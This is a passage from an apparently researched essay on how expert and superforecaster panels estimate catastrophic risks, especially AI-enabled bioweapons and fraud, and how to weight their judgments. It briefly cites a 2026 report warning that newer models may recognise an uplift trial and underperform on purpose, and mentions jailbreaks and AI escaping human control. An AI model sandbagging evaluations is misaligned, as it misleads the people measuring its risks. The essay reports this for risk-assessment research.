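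The lack of an attack by 2013 hardly counts against the commission, because under the condition it attached, governments may have done enough to prevent one. The commission repeated its warning in January 2010, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010), so it evidently didn't think they had done enough by then. But it hadn't said what would count as decisive action, so nobody can tell whether the condition was met. It could have avoided this problem by giving two probabilities, one with its recommendations carried out and one without. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised the reliance on worst cases, and wanted assessments that also considered the political and social obstacles to building a biological weapon.

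In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015), 59 American experts in fields such as biology, public health and national security estimated the chance that a biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The organisers used a Delphi procedure with two anonymous rounds. According to *Risk* (2015), a reposted Ars Technica article, the answers ranged from 1 to 100 percent and averaged 57.5 percent. Biologists gave lower estimates than the others, and baby boomers gave higher ones than younger participants.

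The experts disagreed so much that their average is hardly a result. Whatever the true probability was, at least one expert was wrong by 49.5 percentage points or more. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie 2015) presents this disagreement as a main finding, which is fairer than quoting the average alone. The panel agreed more on comparisons, and considered use by states significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other groups. Although 51 of the 59 experts thought there was a "red line" that research on biological threats shouldn't cross, few of them said where it was.

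Past attacks provide a rough check on the average. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with Salmonella and sickened 751 people. If that was the only attack on this scale in the four decades before the survey, the historical rate implies about a 20 percent chance per decade. An expert could reasonably have given a higher estimate because biotechnology was becoming cheaper, but an average of 57.5 percent needed a strong argument.

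Lugar's survey and the Delphi study cover successive decades, so their forecasts of biological attacks can be combined. Their averages imply about a 29 percent chance that both decades would pass without a major attack. A forecast of 20 percent per decade would have implied a 64 percent chance. The absence of a major attack in either decade therefore favours the lower forecast, but only by a factor of about two. The studies also define an attack differently, because Lugar's survey required numerous deaths.

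Bird flu is a comparison case with no attacker. In October 2005 Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues asked experts how likely it was that the H5N1 virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Their *Expert Judgments of Pandemic Influenza Risks* (2006) gives medians of 15 percent for medical experts and 60 percent for experts from other fields. The virus didn't begin to spread that way, which fits the medical experts' forecast better but is consistent with both. The organisers could have quadrupled the estimate by inviting experts from other fields instead of medical experts.

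### Clearer failures

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows that one event can refute a sufficiently confident forecast. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared NASA's estimates in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers' estimate implied a 22 percent chance of a loss within 25 flights.

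The managers had relevant data available. Feynman reported that a safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Modern equipment and extra care might justify a lower figure for the shuttle, but not one thousands of times lower. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate. The managers were responsible for the shuttle's success and produced a number that suited NASA, while engineers with more direct knowledge disagreed. An AI company assessing the risks of its own product could repeat this mistake.

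American intelligence agencies made a different mistake in October 2002, when they judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found munitions from before 1991 but no stockpiles. Prevention can't explain the error, because the agencies were describing weapons they believed already existed. However, if "high confidence" meant about 90 percent, about one such judgment in ten should be wrong, so the outcome alone still isn't conclusive.

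A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Much of the case for a biological programme depended on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Many analysts agreed because they were using the same bad evidence, and averaging judgments doesn't remove an error they all share.

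Forecasts of Covid-19 were easier to check because the answers arrived within months. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts to predict four quantities, including how many people in the UK would die of the disease by the end of the year. As they report in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), the experts gave ranges they were 75 percent confident would contain the truth, but only 44 percent of the ranges did. For members of the public, the figure was 12 percent. The experts' knowledge clearly helped, but they still greatly overestimated it. The four answers were linked, so one unexpected wave of infections could make many ranges miss together. AI threat estimates have the same weakness, because one unexpected advance in AI could raise the risk of several attacks at once.

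## Should the panel be domain experts or proven forecasters?

The British experts forecast Covid-19 much better than the public did. But organisers who doubt domain experts can turn to superforecasters rather than the public. Superforecasters needn't know anything about viruses or malware. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on a public forecasting website.

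The argument for inviting proven forecasters is that their accuracy was measured over several years of tournaments and persisted. They also have less at stake than specialists whose reputations depend on the threat. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink.

Supporters of domain experts reply that this record comes from a different kind of question. Superforecasters proved themselves mainly on questions about politics and economics, looking up to about two years ahead. Hadshar sees limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike any in the past. Even Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, writes with Karger and Atanasov in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for the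 gravest risks, because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right. A specialist may also know about an unpublished advance, or about a laboratory step that most people fail when they try it.

Since 2022 researchers have put the same AI questions to both groups, and some of the answers are now known.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, they worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written rationales, and the organisers gave prizes for good rationales.

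Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores.

Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

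| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |

The AI figures cover every way AI might cause the harm, including systems that escape human control, so they aren't estimates of misuse alone. But they show how much the choice of panel can matter. The experts' estimate is almost six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 35 times theirs for one by 2030.

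The ranking also depends on the harm threshold. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, about twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. But they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, at 0.38 percent against 0.074 percent. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was short of funding at the time, which is a separate question from how dangerous it is.

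### Why neither side moved

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups together.

Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proven wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings fit the explanation, but they are stronger evidence about the worried participants than about the superforecasters, who didn't change their forecasts either.

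In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing slow exchanges in written threads among about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another had wanted calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A commenter also pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. These problems make the tournament weaker evidence against discussion in general.

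The disagreement also wasn't mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, compared with nine times before. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, so few early results could prove either side wrong.

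The experts should not be treated as typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. Recruiting AI specialists elsewhere might have produced a smaller gap between the two groups' forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring appears to favour the lower risk estimates, because participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates themselves. But superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may know each other's opinions.

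### How the early questions turned out

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
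| The observed score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities would give the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The chance of all four results occurring can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3 percent on the superforecasters' numbers and 8.6 percent on the experts'. But one mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses, so they aren't four separate failures.

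The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate when technology moved slowly and less accurate when it moved fast.

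Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference in accuracy between the groups. For short-run questions, an organiser with a limited budget should therefore prioritise getting enough independent answers over choosing which kind of person to invite.

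Yet two formulas that anyone could apply, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The medians may have slightly beaten the first formula, but they didn't beat the second. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. An AI threat panel should therefore have to explain any departure from a trend in recorded fraud, but for engineered pathogens there is no trend to extend.

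The results don't help to decide whether 12 percent or 2.13 percent is the better estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero.

If organisers invite both groups, they should publish the two medians separately. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered the AI catastrophe question. A combined median would probably have been close to the superforecasters' figure because there were nearly three times as many of them.

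### An epidemic forecast and its early test

Experts and generalist forecasters agreed much more about epidemics in the study by Williams and colleagues, which produced the estimates of 0.3 and 1.5 percent a year. The 46 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The organisers chose the 22 generalists for their strong results in geopolitical tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the generalists' answers were similar to the experts'. The question may have made agreement easier because it concerned a single year and a death toll that past epidemics have exceeded, whereas the tournament question concerned the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100.

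The organisers asked how thirteen possible AI capabilities would change the risk, and how safeguards would affect it. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent if two safeguards were also in place. The first would require AI companies to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two safeguards together would remove about 90 percent of the risk that AI added.

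These conditional estimates are hard to reconcile. The experts' median was 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of virologists on a test, but only 1.25 percent if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The difference between two medians from 46 people may be noise, but the second should have been clearly higher because that development sounds far more dangerous. Perhaps many participants raised their estimate by a similar amount for anything that sounded alarming.

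OpenAI's o3 had met the test condition by April 2025. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. If the panel's conditional estimates are taken at face value, a new panel should have put the risk at about 1.5 percent.

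The estimate did not move to the conditional figure after the condition was met. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 people, who gave a median of 0.3 percent for 2028, even though their question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, and some in the second may not have known about o3's score. Matching the virologists may also have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical surprise than it did once it had happened and little in the world had changed. In either case, organisers have to ask again once a condition is met, because they can't assume that a panel's estimate will match the conditional figure.

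### Forecasting a laboratory trial

That survey's main purpose was to forecast an experiment whose results nobody on the panel had seen. The research nonprofit Active Site wanted to know whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

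Only 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone managed all three, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had AI. Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both rates. The last column shows the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
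| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Whole panel, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumption in the trial's own planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the other two groups'. All three groups overestimated the success rate with AI. If the true rate had been 16 percent, as the median superforecaster thought, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4 percent. The virologists were furthest off, since their forecast implied about 31 successes.

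This weakens the case for leaving laboratory questions to laboratory specialists. Virologists may judge beginners by the students they supervise, who chose the work and can ask for help. They may therefore know how often trained people fail without knowing how often untrained people do.

But a threat panel mainly wants to know how much AI adds, and the virologists' forecasts look better on that question. Their medians imply that AI multiplies success by 1.3, the smallest of the predicted ratios. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. On the main measure the range was 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. So the trial showed that the panel misjudged how hard the work is, but it couldn't show which group best judged AI's contribution.

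The differences between groups are also uncertain. For the rate with AI, the contrast between virologists and everyone else had a p-value of 0.065, and the other contrasts were weaker. Parry and colleagues call the order of the groups robust because it held in more than 75 percent of their simulated resamples. That leaves a substantial chance that other panels of the same size would produce a different order.

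Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. On the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, who included ten superforecasters and no virologists, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. These changes are small for people who had just learned that AI users succeeded about a fifth as often as expected. One reason may be that the question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, which don't depend on whether beginners can build a virus. An organiser who wants to rank deliberate misuse should ask about deliberate releases separately.

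The range of estimates narrowed more than the median moved. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. Participants saw the trial and each other's answers at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which of the two narrowed the range.

The panel regarded such trials as informative. The median participant put the outbreak risk at 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Here at least, the estimates moved in the expected direction. They moved by less than the fivefold difference in laboratory success, which is reasonable because an attacker must do much more than complete three tasks.

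### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025, participants estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median estimate was 60 percent. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30 percent, and another quarter gave more than 81 percent.

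It took about a year. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it has passed several independent checks (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The delay affects who gets paid and when, and could affect any forecast that depends on the institute's verdict, but it doesn't change what AI has shown it can do.

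The experts' mistake was about timing. If the chance were the same every year, 60 percent by 2040 would mean roughly 6 percent a year, or about 7 or 8 percent by November 2026. Even for an expert who gave 81 percent by 2040, the figure for November 2026 would be no more than about 15 percent. Anyone who expected AI to improve would have put more of the probability in later years, making these early figures lower still.

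The panel made similar mistakes on shorter-term questions. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so five correct answers were enough to reach 33 percent.

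In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

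By then the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Over nine months, they had also raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts had. So the tournament's finding that superforecasters expect less from AI may already be out of date. Their willingness to change their minds when the evidence came in also counts in their favour.

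### Test scores and physical work

Panels of both kinds have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate how much it would help people in a laboratory. This is surprising, because someone who was simply too pessimistic about AI's abilities would have underestimated both.

Part of the explanation is that the two measures differ more than they seem to. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. In the laboratory trial, AI made success on a typical task perhaps 1.4 times as likely.

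Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to show than to describe. The people without AI, who were in the same position as the forecasters, became more convinced during the trial that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced.

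They may also have paid too little attention to how the chance of failure grows over several steps. Someone who gives beginners a 65 percent chance at each of three independent tasks arrives at 27 percent for all three, which was the panel's median. Overestimating even one task can make that combined forecast far too high. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69 percent of participants with AI kept cells alive, but only 16 percent assembled the DNA and 18 percent produced the virus.

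There is little evidence for this pattern. The test scores all reflect the same advance in language models, and the laboratory evidence comes from one trial. If AI had doubled the odds of success, that trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science experiments, so their overestimate in the laboratory trial may have little to do with AI. One result from the trial also contradicts the pattern, because beginners without AI were much better at keeping cells alive than the organisers had expected.

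The result also comes from beginners using mid-2025 models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still finds large uplift for information and low, uncertain uplift for the full physical process, but warns that newer models may recognise such a trial and underperform. After seeing the results, Parry's panel expected 7 percent of AI users to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts assume slow, steady progress, as did the earlier forecasts for the mathematics and programming tests, which AI exceeded.

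If the pattern holds, panels will tend to underestimate the risk from attacks that criminals can carry out almost entirely on a computer, such as malware and voice cloning, and overestimate the risk from attacks that need laboratory skill. That could reverse the order of two threats with similar expected harm, but it probably wouldn't close a gap as large as the hundredfold one between Righetti's estimate for engineered epidemics and the recorded losses from fraud. When Parry's panel learned that it had overestimated success with AI fivefold, its median estimate of the outbreak risk fell by only a third.

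## Does accuracy on calibration questions carry over to the threats?

Calibration questions help a threat panel only if the experts who do well on them also do better on the target questions. Researchers can seldom wait for the target questions to resolve, so they test this with cross-validation. They divide a finished study's calibration questions into a training set, used to weight the experts, and a test set, which stands in for the target questions.

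Without the split, performance weighting has an unfair advantage, because an expert who was lucky on ten questions gets a high weight, and the same luck then raises the weighted pool's score on those questions.

### The dispute over cross-validation

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weighting on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21 percent of the time.

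Lin and Cheng ran the same kind of test on more studies and got mixed results. Performance weighting was significantly better in their first analysis, of 28 studies, but *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), which covered 40, found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies, so errors in their code may have affected the results.

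Cooke's main objection is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, uses the example of a coin to which one expert gives an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each expert gets half the weight, and the pooled forecast gives heads a 50 percent chance. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert seem more accurate and gives that expert four times the second's weight. The pooled forecast then gives tails only a 32 percent chance, even though the removed toss was tails. In the same way, removing a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32 percent. Over ten tosses, the pooled forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that equal weights would.

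The bias is real, because the missing toss always counts against the new weights, while a fresh toss would do so only about half the time. The example doesn't show how large the bias is in real studies, where experts aren't perfectly matched. Some of the loss is genuine, because weights that change this much after one answer are unreliable. In a nuclear safety study with 23 calibration questions, the leading expert had 77 percent of the weight, and removing one question could lower that to 41 percent or raise it to 100 percent.

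Cooke (2008) replied to Clemen with a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions, split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Halving may have a similar bias, because each expert's total number of misses is fixed, so fewer misses in one half mean more in the other.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani then tried every possible split, or 1,022 splits for a study with ten questions. Performance weighting had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by information) in 45 of 62 studies. Its median was also closer to the truth in 74 percent of 75 million predictions, though the predictions all came from the same 62 studies and are far from independent.

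Many of those splits set the weights from only one or two questions, which no real panel would do. Colson and Cooke therefore put 80 percent of the questions in the training set. With ten questions, that means training on eight and testing on two, in all 45 possible ways. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 newer studies, a result with less than a one in a thousand chance if the methods were equally good. The choice of 80 percent helped somewhat, since performance weighting did better in 23 studies when they averaged over training sets of every size.

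Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42. The 49 include the earlier 33, so performance weighting must have won in all 16 added studies, unless some of the earlier results changed.

The favourable results come largely from one group of researchers. Cooke, who invented the method, co-wrote both later analyses. Mazzuchi worked on Eggstaff's study and the 49-panel study, and all three analyses use versions of Eggstaff's code. This overlap isn't a reason to dismiss the results, because the data are public, and Colson and Cooke checked the code against the standard software and corrected some errors. But it would add more if an outside team repeated the analysis with its own code than if the same group did another one.

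### Narrower ranges and more misses

These counts use the combined score for statistical accuracy and information. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted pool had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 on the test questions, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted pool. But in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the performance-weighted pool's information score was about twice as high, which roughly corresponds to ranges half as wide. Multiplying 0.43 ÷ 0.54 by 2 gives 1.6, close to the average advantage of 1.63 that Cooke and colleagues report. Performance weighting therefore does better on the combined score only because its ranges are narrower.

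The average score fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which Cooke and colleagues call a modest loss of accuracy. If the truth is as likely to fall above a pool's 90 percent ranges as below them, an average of 0.54 means that the ranges contain the truth about 88 percent of the time, and an average of 0.43 means about 74 percent. The drop looks small beside individual experts' scores, which often differ by factors of thousands, but scores based on two test questions vary much less. They can take only five values, from 0.007 to 0.94, and a perfectly calibrated pool would average 0.56.

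That conversion is rough, since some test sets had more than two questions, but it shows the trade-off organisers face between fewer surprises and narrower ranges. An insurer that loses money by holding too large a reserve might accept twice as many surprises in return for ranges half as wide, but a health ministry deciding how many hospital beds an epidemic could require probably shouldn't. Someone who only wants a best estimate can give more weight to Eggstaff's result on medians, which doesn't depend on the reward for narrowness.

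The advantage of performance weighting also depends on having at least one very good expert. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was on average 2.1 times the equally weighted pool's, compared with 1.2 times otherwise. Cooke describes a medical panel of eight experts who all scored poorly. Performance weights based on one or two questions beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 comparisons, perhaps because one expert did well on those questions by luck and got most of the weight.

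A good average result doesn't validate the weights of any particular panel. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, the 16 calibration questions allow 560 training sets of 13. Eight of the 20 experts got some weight on at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Colson and Cooke sensibly suggest that organisers run the cross-validation on their own panel and consider equal weights if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights.

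### Are the differences between experts luck?

Cross-validation uses very small test sets, so Cooke and colleagues also tested the experts directly by scrambling their answers. Suppose 15 experts each answer ten calibration questions. For each question, a computer randomly assigns the 15 answers to 15 imaginary experts, one to each. If one real expert missed seven true values because they always give narrow ranges, the scrambling spreads those misses across the panel. If the expert was just unlucky, the scrambled panel should look much like the real one.

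Researchers shuffled the answers among the experts in each of 49 panels 1,000 times. When a few people account for most of the misses, everyone else scores well, which raises the panel's average statistical accuracy. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real average should be higher than 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 panels. It was higher in 20. The researchers estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

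This is convincing evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating ranges. It doesn't refute the assumption that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting, though Cooke and colleagues say it does. Even when experts differ, ten questions can measure the differences so badly that the estimated weights give worse results than equal weights. In one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weighting was worse than equal weighting for training sets of every size.

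Scrambling also reproduced the real panels' lowest scores less well than their highest. So the evidence that some experts are consistently bad is stronger than the evidence that some are consistently excellent. This supports giving no weight to people who do very badly more strongly than it supports giving nearly all the weight to the top one or two.

### Results from other researchers

Hemming, Hanea and other researchers connected with the University of Melbourne, who developed the IDEA protocol, tested performance weights in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They reused the eight groups' final estimates from their Great Barrier Reef study, which had 13 questions. Optimised performance weights left the typical group's statistical accuracy at 0.36, the same as with equal weights, but raised its information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. The researchers scored the combined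 estimates on the same questions that set the weights, so the results don't show whether skill carries over to other questions, as they acknowledge. Even with that advantage, some groups' best estimates under optimised weights were less accurate than the median individual's.

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, reports a better test of whether accuracy persists. The team took part in the US intelligence forecasting tournament, which used yes-or-no questions such as whether Turkey would release a jailed Kurdish leader by a given date. They put the previous year's most accurate participants in one group without telling them why. That group did better than the others in every year they tried this, but its lead wasn't statistically significant in the year for which they report a test. Adding performance weights within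 the group improved its score slightly, again not significantly. Everyone in the group already had a good record, so there was little room for improvement.

The psychologists Bolger and Rowe doubt that anyone can measure expertise reliably enough to justify weighting experts unequally. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments can settle the matter.

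Cross-validation takes the training and test questions from the same list, so the two sets usually have the same authors and cover the same field. The real target questions may be quite different. To test whether accuracy carries over to them, one team could write the calibration questions and another could write target questions that resolve a year later, with neither seeing the other's list. Organisers could run this experiment on AI-enabled fraud now.

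### How far forecasting skill carries over

Forecasting tournaments give some idea of how much less skill carries over as questions become less similar. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects correlations from earlier research, where 1 would mean that the ranking of forecasters carries over perfectly and 0 that it doesn't at all.

| Comparison | Correlation |
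|---|---|
| Accuracy on two random halves of the same questions | 0.75 |
| Accuracy rank in one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Calibration on short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 |
| Calibration inside and outside an expert's specialty | 0.39 |

The rows come from different studies and measures, so small differences between them mean little. A correlation of 0.39 implies that calibration inside a specialty accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in calibration outside it, so a malware analyst's excellent record on cybercrime is weak evidence about the same person's judgment of engineered viruses. That record is still a better guide than reputation, since a common measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work had correlations of 0 and 0.15 with accuracy in two studies.

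None of these comparisons involves an unprecedented catastrophe. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risks, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably have changed the combined estimates little.

### Calibration questions for AI misuse

Besides covering the same subject as the target questions, calibration questions should have the same format and be neither easy to guess nor hopelessly hard, according to Hemming and colleagues. They want at least two people who know the field to review the list. For AI misuse, the following questions would each test a different part of a threat estimate:

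| Calibration question | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| What losses from complaints mentioning AI will the FBI report for this year? | Knowledge of the scale and growth of reported fraud | Unreported fraud, and attacks without precedent |
| What will the best public model score on a named virology or hacking test in six months? | Knowledge of how fast AI is improving | Whether a higher score helps an attacker |
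| How many beginners in a controlled trial will complete a laboratory task with AI, and how many without it? | Judgment of technical difficulty and uplift | Whether anyone will attempt an attack, and what trained groups can do |
| What share of employees will click on AI-written links in an authorised phishing exercise? | The chance that one step of an attack succeeds | The number of attackers, and the damage they do |

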